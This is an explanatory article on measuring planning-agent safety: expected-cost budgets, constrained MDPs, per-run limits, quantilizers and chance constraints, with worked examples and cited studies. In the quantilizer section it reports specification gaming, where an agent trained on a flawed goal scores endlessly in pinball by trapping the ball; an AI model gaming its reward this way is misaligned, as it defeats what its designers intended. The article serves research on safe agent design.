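# Measuring the safety of planning agents: expected cost, chance constraints and the frequency of harm by severity

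## Planning agents, harmful events and what a safety measure summarises

A planning agent chooses its actions by predicting their consequences several steps ahead and comparing the results. Examples include a robot that picks a route through a crowd and a chess program that searches through possible lines of play. Outside games, the results of most actions are uncertain, so the same agent, starting from the same position, may finish one run without incident and injure someone on the next. A single run therefore reveals little about the agent's safety, which depends on all the runs that could happen and how likely each one is. A safety measure summarises this distribution in a form short enough to compare, such as the average cost of harm, the probability that any harm occurs, or a list of how often harm of each severity occurs. Different measures can rank the same two agents differently,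 and explaining why requires a probabilistic model of the agent and its surroundings.

### The Markov decision process

The standard description is the Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a mobile robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery charge, either high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, return to base and recharge. Transition probabilities, written p(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A search that starts on a high charge may leave the charge low but never empties the battery. A search that starts on a low charge may empty it, and then someone has to rescue the robot. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, which here is one point for each can and minus three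 for each rescue.

A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The horizon is the number of steps in a run.

The chapter leaves the robot's transition probabilities as symbols. Suppose that a search on a high charge leaves it low with probability 0.3, that a search on a low charge empties the battery with probability 0.2, and that the robot starts on a high charge with a horizon of three steps. If its policy is to search every time, the battery can die in three ways:

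- The charge drops at the first step and the battery dies at the second: 0.3 × 0.2, or 6% of runs.
- The charge drops at the second step and the battery dies at the third: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 4.2%.
- The charge drops at the first step, the robot gets away with one search, and the battery dies at the third: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 4.8%.

In total, the robot needs rescuing in 15% of runs. In the same office with the same battery, it never needs rescuing if its policy is to search when its charge is high and recharge when it is low. In any MDP, the probability of a trajectory is likewise the probability of its first state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the next state follows. An MDP and a policy together therefore determine the probability of every trajectory.

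The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. The chapter treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if worn tyres make a skid more likely, the state must include tyre wear. The chapter also usually counts a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. The transition probabilities therefore account for a jammed motor in the same way as a wet floor.

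*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned predictive models by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two kinds of agent. One searches through predicted futures at every step. The other learns a policy in advance from imagined trajectories and uses no model once it is running. The difference matters little for measuring safety, because both kinds end up with a rule that maps situations to actions, and that rule has a distribution of trajectories.

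The agent often sees only part of the state. The can-collecting robot might have a faulty battery gauge, or an obstacle might stand behind a door. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought methods from operations research to this harder problem. The agent has to act on the history of what it has observed and done, or on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may support the same prediction of reward but differ in the fact that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. An assessor who measures safety still works with trajectories of true states, because an obstacle that the agent has lost track of can still injure someone.

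### Harm, cost, severity and exposure

In the office example, a rescue reduces the reward, but four cans more than offset it. That may be sensible for a flat battery, but if collisions with people were treated the same way, enough cans would offset an injury. Work on safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward while holding them to safety requirements, usually measures safety separately. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assign each state and action a non-negative safety cost, separate from the task reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms this cost may take. It may be an indicator that the agent has entered an unsafe state, which is 1 for both a scratched door and a broken leg, or it may measure the damage.

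Assessors must first list what counts as harm, and a harmful event is anything on that list that occurs within a trajectory. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) use the related term "failure" for any violation of a specification of how the system should behave. The two concepts only partly overlap. A delivery robot that arrives late may violate its specification without hurting anyone, and a robot may also cause an injury that the specification's drafters did not foresee.

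A severity level is a class of harmful events that are roughly equally bad. For a delivery robot, a scuffed wall might be minor, a broken bone serious and a death catastrophic. Severity levels keep these harms separate instead of combining them on a single cost scale, so they can be used before anyone has decided how many scuffed walls are as bad as one broken bone.

Exposure is the amount of operation over which events are counted, measured in steps, hours, miles, tasks or missions. A count such as two collisions becomes a rate only when divided by exposure, and the choice of unit can considerably change how safe an agent appears. Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, studied simulated walking robots with weakened motors, added loads or slippery feet, which had to choose a route or decline the mission. They set a limit of 5% on how often a robot may pick a route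 it is unlikely to complete, as a share of all missions offered, including those it declined. One of their planners declined 57% of missions on a humanoid robot. If such a planner reached the 5% limit, it would have picked such a route in nearly 12% of the missions it accepted. In what follows, the unit of exposure is the mission, which is one bounded run of the agent.

### What a safety measure is, and what people use it for

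A safety measure is a function that takes the distribution of trajectories under a policy and returns a number or a list of numbers. Wachi and colleagues use a similar "safety constraint function", which assigns a number to each policy. A policy is acceptable if its number is zero or less.

A safety measure gives the same value to policies with the same distribution of trajectories, even if the agents reason very differently. Very different distributions can also get the same value, because the measure reduces each one to a single number. For example, a measure that returns the average loss cannot distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones if the mean is the same.

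The effect of such a measure depends on how it is used. When it serves as an objective, the planner tries to keep it small, usually by maximising the reward minus a multiple of the measure. The designer chooses that multiple but does not directly set the amount of harm, because the agent will accept more harm wherever the extra reward exceeds the added penalty. Iqbal and Kumar ran into a version of this difficulty when they trained route-choosing policies with fixed penalties for routes the robot was unlikely to complete. They found that the best penalty changed whenever the risk target changed.

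When the measure is used as a constraint, the designer sets a limit on it, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest reward within that limit. Reducing risk further earns the planner no extra reward. An agent that refuses every mission may also satisfy the constraint, so Iqbal and Kumar compared how much work their planners did at the same limit. On a simulated four-legged robot, a planner that could only take its preferred route or decline turned down about 32% of missions. Planners that predicted the outcome of each route could switch to an alternative, and they turned down 7 to 8%.

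A regulator, insurer or customer may also use a measure as a reported statistic, calculated from tests or operating records. They can do this without access to the planner's objective, and can apply the same statistic to agents of quite different designs. They may also choose a different measure from the one the designer used. For example, a regulator may assess a planner that minimises average cost only by how often people die.

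### Predicted risk and realised risk

A planner and an outside observer can use the same formula to measure safety and get different values, because the planner applies it to predicted trajectories and the observer applies it to trajectories that actually happen.

The simplest cause is a wrong model. Wang and colleagues note that if the model leaves out a kind of event, the planner can find no violations in its predictions and still be unsafe. A model can also predict the right events with too much confidence. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) tested this by simulating a small wheeled robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. The robot's planner penalised and limited the predicted probability of collision, but they deliberately distorted the uncertainty estimates it received. In the most crowded version,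 with overconfident predictions of where people would walk, the planner's average predicted risk for the next time step stayed below 0.1%, but the robot was within collision distance of a person in about 5% of time steps, more than fifty times the predicted rate.

Exaggerating the uncertainty did not reliably solve the problem. When Serfling and colleagues exaggerated only the uncertainty about the pedestrians, the average predicted risk was 1.59% and the robot reached its goal in 95% of runs. When they also exaggerated the uncertainty about the robot's own position, the predicted risk fell to 0.76%, the success rate fell to 67%, and collisions became somewhat more frequent. They attribute this to dilution, in which the planner spreads the probability of each person's position over such a wide area that little of it falls on any one spot and every path looks fairly safe. The experiment is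 good evidence that this mechanism exists, but because the distortions were deliberate and the corridor was simulated, it is weak evidence of how large the gap between predicted risk and actual collisions is in deployed robots.

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) compared models that forecast pedestrians' paths and found that a smaller average error did not necessarily lead to better planning. Planners succeeded more often when the forecasts' confidence was close to correct, but modest improvements in the accuracy of that confidence made no noticeable difference.

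Planning itself adds a bias towards underestimating risk. Suppose that ten routes each carry a true collision risk of 1%, and that the model estimates 0.5% for five of them and 1.5% for the other five. The estimates are right on average, but a planner that takes the route with the lowest estimate will always take one whose estimated risk is half the true risk. Wang and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which optimisation favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A wider search has more chances to find such errors.

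Planners can also overstate risk, because some replace a probability that is hard to compute with an upper bound. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) analyses a method that divides the permitted risk among the separate ways of failing, so that the true probability of failure is at or below the bound. The difference between the two is usually tiny. For example, two independent hazards of 0.5% each give a bound of 1%, while the true chance of meeting at least one of them is 0.9975%. The bound is reliable only to the extent that the model's probabilities are right.

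Finally, a planner may limit something other than the harm an outsider cares about. In Iqbal and Kumar's experiments, a route counted as feasible if the robot's estimated chance of completing it was at least 70%, and the 5% limit applied to choosing routes below that mark. The limit did not bound falls or failed missions, because a robot that chose only feasible routes could still fail on some of them.

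### Three policies

The running example assumes that the true probabilities are known, because differences between measures are easiest to see without prediction error. An agent carries out 100-step missions and earns the same task reward under any of three policies. The example assumes a safety cost of 1 for a minor event, 100 for a serious event and 10,000 for a catastrophic event. The policies cause only the harm listed in the table.

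| Policy | Share of missions with harm | Harm in each of those missions | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | four minor events | steps 1 to 4 |
| B | 0.4% | one serious event | step 10 |
| C | 0.005% | one catastrophic event | step 100 |

In 100,000 missions, we would expect policy A to cause harm in about 20,000, policy B in about 400 and policy C in about 5. Each harmful mission under policy A involves four events, all minor. Policy B can harm someone or something but never causes a catastrophe. Under policy C, every harmful mission ends in catastrophe.

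## Expected cost: a budget for average harm

The expected cost of a policy is its average total safety cost per mission, with each possible trajectory weighted by its probability. Wachi and colleagues describe limiting expected cost as one of the most popular formulations in safe reinforcement learning. In the running example, policy A causes four minor events in 20% of missions, so its expected cost is 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 0.8. The expected cost is 0.004 × 100 = 0.4 for policy B and 0.00005 × 10,000 = 0.5 for policy C. By this measure, B is the safest policy and A is the least safe. C ranks between them even though it is the only policy that causes catastrophes, and people disagree about whether that ranking is reasonable.

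### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more safety costs and a budget for each. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the theory to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Many later papers multiply each cost by a discount factor, so that later harm counts for less. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead use plain totals over runs that end within a bounded number of steps, which suits the running example. With a single cost, the planner has to solve this problem:

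maximise E[r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)]

subject to E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T)] ≤ d

Here r is the task reward, c is the safety cost, T is the last step of the run and d is the budget. Both averages are over the trajectories of the policy the planner is considering. With a budget of 0.45 per mission, only policy B would be acceptable. Raising the budget to 0.6 would also allow policy C, and raising it to 1 would allow all three.

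### Planning by counting visits

Even a small MDP has too many policies to check one by one. When the transition probabilities are known, the planner can instead work with x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during a run. Together, these numbers form the policy's occupancy measure.

For example, suppose the can-collecting robot searches at every step and a flat battery ends the run. It searches on a high charge once at the first step, 0.7 times on average at the second and 0.49 times at the third, or 2.19 times in all. It searches on a low charge 0.3 times on average at the second step and 0.45 times at the third, or 0.75 times in all. Each search on a low charge empties the battery with probability 0.2, so the expected number of rescues is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, which matches the 15% found by adding up the trajectories.

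The expected reward is therefore the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, and the expected cost is the sum of x(s, a) × c(s, a). Both are linear in x. The planner cannot pick the numbers freely, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + Σ p(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

where ρ(s) is the probability that the run starts in s and the second sum is over all states s′ and actions a′ that could lead there. Finding the non-negative numbers x that satisfy these equations, stay within the budget and give the highest reward is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently at moderate sizes. The policy follows from the solution. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for all actions in s. If runs have a fixed length, the state must include the step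 number, since the best action may change as the end approaches.

### Randomised policies and the price of harm

Often the best policy is for the agent to choose at random. Suppose that a delivery robot can take a long route, which earns 6 points and harms nobody, or a shortcut, which earns 10 points but carries a 2% chance of a serious event with a cost of 100. The shortcut has an expected cost of 2, four times the budget of 0.5, so the robot can't always take it. Always taking the long route would earn only 6 points and use none of the budget. The best policy is to take the shortcut with a probability of 25% on each mission. Its expected cost is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, exactly the budget, and its expected reward is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.

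Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomised policies with problems that have several constraints, but the example shows that one constraint is enough. We can also learn little about any particular mission from the budget, because whenever the robot takes the shortcut, it exposes people to an expected cost of 2, just like a robot that always takes it.

A designer might want to forbid this sort of gambling, but that makes the planning problem harder. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a single constraint. So no known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

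The Lagrange multiplier, λ, replaces the budget with a penalty for each unit of expected cost. The planner then maximises the expected reward minus λ times the expected cost. In the delivery example, λ = 2 makes the shortcut worth 10 − 2 × 2 = 6, the same as the long route. The robot always takes the shortcut if λ is lower and never takes it if λ is higher. λ also measures the value of a slightly larger budget. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 lets the robot take the shortcut in 30% of missions and raises its expected reward from 7 to 7.2, a gain of 2 points per unit of cost. At this λ, the designer is in effect accepting one serious event in exchange for 200 points of reward.

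When the penalty weight λ is exactly 2, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so setting λ is not enough to make the robot take the shortcut a quarter of the time. Many learning algorithms therefore keep adjusting λ, raising it when the measured cost is above the budget and lowering it when the cost is below. Chow and colleagues warn that this procedure can be numerically unstable and offers little assurance about the policies the agent follows while learning.

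### What the cost counts

An indicator cost, added up over a run, counts the unsafe steps, and its average can differ greatly from the average damage. In the running example, with one unsafe step for each harmful event, the two kinds of cost give these averages per mission:

| Policy | Expected number of unsafe steps | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.00005 | 0.5 |

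Policy C is the safest if we count violations, since policy A has 16,000 times as many. But policy B is the safest if we measure damage, and all three policies are then within a factor of two of each other. Counting violations is reasonable only when they are about equally bad, or when nobody can say how bad each one is.

Much of the experimental evidence nevertheless relies on counts. Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks, in 2019. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) calls it the first standard set of environments for the field. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, added more robots, tasks and algorithms. These benchmarks measure safety mainly by the average cost per episode after training. Safety Gym also uses the cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps.

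Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Averaged over three training runs, the final policies met the budget in three of the fifteen combinations of algorithm and task. The worst combination had an average cost of 369. The study used small neural networks and few training runs, so it cannot settle which algorithm is best, but it shows that an agent trained with a budget may still exceed it.

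Eckel and colleagues were mainly concerned that an average doesn't show how violations cluster. They built a simple task called Circle2D, in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden zone. They compare two trajectories with similar total costs. In one, the agent stays in the zone for eight steps in a row, while in the other it never stays for more than three. They argue that the long stay is worse, so they propose a score based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, divided by the trajectory's length. They take the worst trajectory from each batch of experience, then average over the worst batches in each third of training.

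In the hardest version of Circle2D, two of the algorithms had the same cost rate, 0.11: constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost, and WCSAC, which limits the average cost in the worst half of cases. In the last third of training, CPO scored 0.20 on the new measure and WCSAC scored 0.50, which means that in its worst batches the WCSAC agent spent about half of an episode in the forbidden zone without a break. Taking the worst trajectory in each batch put CPO at a disadvantage, because its batches held ten trajectories and WCSAC's held only one, but CPO still had the lower score.

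WCSAC had longer violations than CPO during training, but its final policy was safer, with an average cost of 0.01 compared with 8.28 for CPO, against a budget of 5. A third algorithm, TRPO-Lag, had a score as low as 0.19 because it took the shortest path straight through the zone, and its final policy had a cost of 9 per episode. An agent that ignores the constraint can therefore still have a low score on consecutive steps.

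Episode length can also distort the average. In a task with a hopping robot, episodes can end early. TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than another algorithm early in training, but its episodes were much shorter and its longest unsafe runs took up a larger share of each one.

Although simple, these simulations show that behaviour can differ greatly even when the average cost is the same. They don't show that averaging is at fault, because every unsafe step had a cost of 1. If long stays in the zone are worse than short ones, the designer could make the cost rise with each consecutive step. The state would then have to include how long the agent has been in the zone.

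### The case for the mean

The strongest practical argument for expected cost is that it is additive. A mission's expected cost is the sum of the expected costs of its steps, and a fleet's is the sum over its missions. If 1,000 robots each carry out 100 missions under policy B, their expected total cost is 100,000 × 0.4 = 40,000, which corresponds to about 400 serious events. If the robots shared a software fault that made accidents happen together, some months would be much worse than others, but the average would not change. An operator can therefore divide an annual budget for expected cost among missions without working out how accidents in one affect accidents in another.

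Additivity also suits the way planners work. The expected cost from any state onwards is the cost of the next action plus the average expected cost from the states that may follow. McMahan uses this to split a budget b among the possible next states s′. Any split is acceptable if

c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ≤ b

where b(s′) is the budget that the agent will have if it reaches s′. For example, suppose that the budget is 0.5, the next action costs 0.1 and two next states are equally likely. The planner may allow an expected cost of 0.8 after one of them if it allows none after the other, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

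Chow and colleagues apply the same idea to learning. They start from a policy that already meets the budget and use it to set a ceiling on the expected future cost from each state. If the agent's choice in every state stays under these ceilings, the whole policy stays within the budget, so the algorithm can check safety one state at a time. This helps keep the agent within its budget during and after training.

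The best policy is much easier to compute under an expected-cost budget than under other constraints. Linear programming finds it in polynomial time when the model is known and the policy may randomise. McMahan compares this with limits on the probability of exceeding a budget and with limits that must hold in every run. Finding the best policy under either kind of limit is NP-hard, even when the policy may randomise.

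### The objection about rare catastrophes

Suppose an operator switches from policy A to policy C. Over 100,000 missions, the switch would prevent about 80,000 minor events and cause about five catastrophes. The expected total cost would fall from 80,000 to 50,000, so by this measure the agent becomes safer. If the minor events are scuffed walls and the catastrophes are deaths, many people would find that conclusion absurd. Eckel and colleagues raise the same objection to expected cost in general.

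The usual defence comes from expected utility theory, which holds that a rational agent maximises the average of a utility that already reflects how good or bad each outcome is. On this view, the averaging is sound and the mistake is in the cost scale. Giving a catastrophe a cost of 10,000 means treating it as exactly as bad as 10,000 minor events. Switching from A to C prevents 80,000 minor events but adds five catastrophes, or one for every 16,000 minor events prevented. Someone who rejects the switch must therefore think that a catastrophe is worse than 16,000 minor events, and should set its cost above 16,000. If the cost were 20,000, policy C would have an expected cost of 1, and policy A would be rated safer.

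The defence also allows for some risk aversion. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a contributor who had proposed making AI systems risk-averse pointed out that one kind of risk aversion, in which each further gain is worth less than the one before, is compatible with maximising expected utility. Similarly, an assessor may count an accident with ten deaths as more than ten times as bad as an accident with one. The costs of separate accidents can still be added together, so planning is no harder. But if the assessor applies this aversion to the total number of deaths in a year, the cost of one more death depends on how many have already happened. The costs of separate missions can then no longer be added together, so the mean loses its main practical advantage.

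Raising the cost assigned to a catastrophe does not satisfy everyone, because at any finite cost a catastrophe becomes acceptable if it is rare enough. Suppose that a catastrophe costs 20,000 but policy C causes one in only 0.002% of missions. Its expected cost is then 0.4, half that of policy A, and an operator who chose C over A would be accepting two deaths per 100,000 missions to prevent 80,000 scuffed walls. Someone who believes that no number of scuffed walls can justify a death will reject any finite cost. A defender of the mean can reply that people often accept a small risk of death for a minor benefit, for instance when they drive across town to save a little money. This disagreement is about ethics, and data on the agents would not resolve it.

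A CMDP can have several costs with separate budgets, which allows a compromise. The designer could give catastrophes their own cost, with a budget of one per 100,000 missions, and policy C would then be unacceptable however few walls it scuffed. That budget still limits an average, and the planner will use it up whenever that earns more reward.

The expected-utility argument is persuasive when someone has thought carefully about the cost scale. It does not support the benchmarks described above, which assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step because that is simple to program.

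### Limits that hold in every run

Some designers want a limit that applies to each run instead of the average. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost of a run to stay within a budget B with probability 1. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter version, the anytime constraint, under which the running total must also stay within B at every step. They give the example of a car, which cannot run on expected or future fuel. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, so a route may use less than a tankful overall and still leave the car stranded halfway. Safety costs are never negative, so the running total of harm cannot fall and the two constraints are equivalent.

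In the running example, such a limit reverses the result for policy A. A single mission can cost at most 4 under policy A, 100 under policy B and 10,000 under policy C. With a limit of 50 per mission, only policy A is acceptable, although it has the highest expected cost. The limit applies however unlikely a violation is, so policy C would fail even if it caused a catastrophe only once in a billion missions. If every action carries a slight chance of serious harm, an agent may be able to meet a strict limit only by refusing to act, and sometimes refusing to act also violates the limit.

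A budget for average cost does not give this kind of protection. The delivery robot that takes the shortcut in a quarter of its missions has an expected cost of 0.5, but 0.5% of its missions have a cost of 100, which is 200 times the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that in general there is no limit to how far the best policy under an expected-cost budget can exceed that budget in a single run.

The stricter limit requires the agent to remember how much cost it has incurred so far, because an action that is fine early in the run may break the limit later. It also removes the need to randomise. If a randomised policy never breaks the limit, neither does any single choice it might make, so the agent can always make the most rewarding one.

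Guaranteeing that every mission stays within the cost limit makes planning much harder. Suppose that a robot can accept or decline three jobs, and that its total cost must not exceed 10. The first job earns 9 points at a cost of 6, and the other two each earn 7 points at a cost of 5. If the limit applies only on average, the robot can always accept the first job and accept the second in 80% of missions. Its expected cost is 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 and its expected reward is 14.6, but its actual cost is 11 in 80% of missions. If the limit applies to every mission, the best plan is to decline the first job and accept the other two, for 14 points. This plan leaves out the job with the best ratio of reward to cost, so the robot has to compare combinations of jobs to find it.

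With a long list of jobs, this is the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. McMahan and Zhu use it to show that planning under an anytime constraint is NP-complete even when the environment has a single state, the agent has two actions and nothing is uncertain. With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

These results concern the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. McMahan and Zhu give an exact method that adds the running total cost to the state and removes every action that could break the limit, which leaves an ordinary MDP. The method is fast when only a few totals are possible. With whole-number costs and a limit of 50, for example, there are at most 51. For harder cases, McMahan later found a polynomial-time algorithm that works for any fixed number of constraints. Its policy earns at least as much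 reward as the best policy that obeys the limits, but it may exceed those limits by a small amount that the designer chooses.

### A bound for harms that nobody has listed

All these methods rely on a designer to list the harms in advance and give each one a cost. An agent that searches widely may find a plan that earns a high reward but causes an unlisted kind of harm. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the expected cost of even these harms. *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that the agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would choose each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward and chooses at random from the best fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, chooses from the top 10%.

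The bound follows in two steps, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out formally. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops the actions outside the top fraction and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. Since the rest had a total probability of q, each becomes 1/q times as likely, and no action can become more likely than that. An action on the borderline may be only partly included. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is any cost that is never negative, then

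Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a)/q

The left side is the expected cost of the quantilizer, and the right side is the expected cost of the base distribution divided by q. The argument assumes only that c is never negative, so the bound holds even for harms the designer never thought of. The two sides are equal when all the harm comes from actions in the top fraction.

Suppose plans drawn from the base distribution are as dangerous as policy C, with one catastrophe in 20,000 missions and an expected cost of 0.5. A 0.1-quantilizer then has an expected cost of at most 5, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 50. If we instead count each catastrophe as a cost of 1, the same reasoning limits catastrophes to at most one in 2,000 missions for the 0.1-quantilizer and one in 200 for the 0.01-quantilizer. An agent that maximises reward has no such bound, because it may always choose a plan that a person would choose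 only once in a million times.

A quantilizer is also the most productive agent with this guarantee, as *When to use quantilization* explains. If no action may be more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, an agent does best by giving actions as much probability as the rule allows, starting with the best action, until the total reaches 1, which is how a quantilizer works.

The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If it quantilizes separately at each step, the probability of a sequence of actions may rise by a factor of 1/q each time. With q = 0.1, a harm that requires three unusual actions in a row could become 1,000 times as likely. An agent can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, though there may be a huge number of plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to planning over many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

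Carey identifies another weakness, which arises when the base distribution has unlisted benefits as well as unlisted harms. People's actions may look harmless on average because large benefits offset large harms. A quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones, and if the benefits can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit on how badly it might do.

Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts at each. The agents were trained on a flawed stand-in for the true goal. In pinball, for instance, a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents that maximised the flawed one. Compared with agents that simply imitated people, a 0.01-quantilizer did much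 better at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the trained agents only approximated the ideal quantilizer and learned from a sample of human behaviour, so their performance could fall below the guarantee.

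## Chance constraints: a limit on the probability of harm

A chance constraint requires the probability of a specified harmful event to stay at or below a limit. The designer decides which events count and how often they may happen, without having to put a cost on them. In the running example, the probability that a mission involves any harm is 0.2 for policy A, 0.004 for policy B and 0.00005 for policy C, so only B and C meet a limit of 1%. B was the safest policy by expected cost, but C is the safest by the probability of harm, even though it is the only one that causes catastrophes.

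Chance constraints come from industrial planning. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) studies how to schedule the production of heating oil when weather and demand are uncertain. A refiner that had to meet every possible demand would need enormous stocks in case of an unusually cold winter. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) sets out a general approach to planning over time under uncertainty, in which the planner looks for the best decision rules. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) allows a plan to violate its constraints up to stated probabilities, and shows that, under certain conditions, the planner can replace such a problem with one that contains no random quantities. For example, suppose that demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of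 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. A limit of 1% on the probability of running out then becomes a requirement to hold at least 123.3 units.

### Single steps and whole missions

A mission gives an agent many opportunities to cause harm, so the designer must decide what period the limit covers. A single-step chance constraint limits the probability of harm at each step taken separately. If U is the set of unsafe states and s_t is the state at step t, it requires

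P(s_t ∈ U) ≤ δ for every step t

A joint chance constraint limits the probability of any violation during the whole mission:

P(s_t ∈ U for at least one step t) ≤ Δ

*Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) gave an early mathematical treatment of limits on joint probabilities.

We can infer little about the risk of a whole mission from a single-step limit. Suppose the probability of a violation is 0.1% at each of 100 steps. The share of missions with a violation could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the same missions go wrong at every step, to 10%, if each violation occurs in a different mission. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) argues that a joint constraint is generally more meaningful for a task with a fixed end. Single-step constraints are popular for controllers that run indefinitely, because the probability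 that such a controller never violates a constraint is usually zero.

### Boole's bound

A joint constraint is harder to plan for, since the risk that the agent can afford at one step depends on the risks at all the others. Many planners avoid this difficulty with an inequality named after George Boole. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a mission. If there is any violation, N is at least 1, and otherwise it is 0. The average of N is therefore at least as large as the probability of a violation:

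P(any violation) ≤ E[N] = P(s₁ ∈ U) + … + P(s_T ∈ U)

A planner that keeps the sum on the right at or below Δ also satisfies the joint constraint. The bound holds whether or not the steps are independent.

The bound overstates the risk more when violations cluster in the same missions. With 100 independent steps at a risk of 0.001 each, the true probability of a violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.0952, and the bound is 0.1. If instead a sensor fault affects one mission in 1,000 and makes every step of that mission unsafe, each step still has a risk of 0.001 and the bound is still 0.1, but the true probability is 0.001, a hundredth of the bound.

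The bound divided by the true probability equals the average number of unsafe steps in missions that have at least one. For policy A, that average is 4, so the bound of 0.8 is four times the true probability of 0.2. For policies B and C, the bound is exact because no mission has more than one unsafe step.

### One bit of memory

The planner can avoid the bound if the state records whether the agent has already violated the constraint. Schmid and colleagues add a bit to the state for this purpose. It starts at 1 in a safe state, switches to 0 at the first violation and stays there. The step at which the bit switches costs 1, and every other step costs 0. The total cost of a mission is then 1 if there was any violation and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost equals the probability of a violation. The joint chance constraint becomes an expected-cost budget of Δ in an MDP with at most twice as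 many states, and standard CMDP methods apply.

The two numbers also matched for the can-collecting robot, since no run could have more than one rescue.

McMahan's hardness result still applies to limits on the probability of exceeding a cost budget, because the agent then has to track a running total of cost instead of a single bit.

### Planning within the limit

Boole's bound remains popular because it lets a planner treat steps separately. In risk allocation, the planner divides the permitted risk Δ among the steps and requires the risk at each step to stay within its share. Equal shares are simple but often wasteful. Suppose that a robot must pass through a crowded doorway and then cross a hall, with a total permitted risk of 1%, and that it can reduce either risk by slowing down. At a risk of δ percent, the doorway takes 9/δ seconds and the hall takes 1/δ seconds. With 0.5% for each,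 the robot needs 18 + 2 = 20 seconds. With 0.75% for the doorway and 0.25% for the hall, it needs 12 + 4 = 16 seconds.

A planner can find a good split of the allowed risk by adjusting it repeatedly. It starts with equal shares for each step and computes the best plan. It then moves risk from steps that use less than their share to steps where the limit forces a slower or longer route, and plans again.

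In a 2015 paper on robotic space exploration, Ono and colleagues combined the bound with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state. As Schmid and colleagues describe it, the planner adds a penalty λ for every unsafe step and searches for the λ at which the sum of the step risks meets the limit. According to the survey by Wachi and colleagues, the method guarantees safety but not the best policy.

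The exact method of Schmid and colleagues charges λ only once, when the memory bit switches. It works as follows:

1. Choose a value of λ and use dynamic programming to find the policy that minimises the expected task cost plus λ times the probability of a violation.
2. Calculate that policy's probability of a violation. If it is too high, raise λ. If it is lower than necessary, reduce λ.
3. Repeat, halving the range of possible values each time, until the range is very small.
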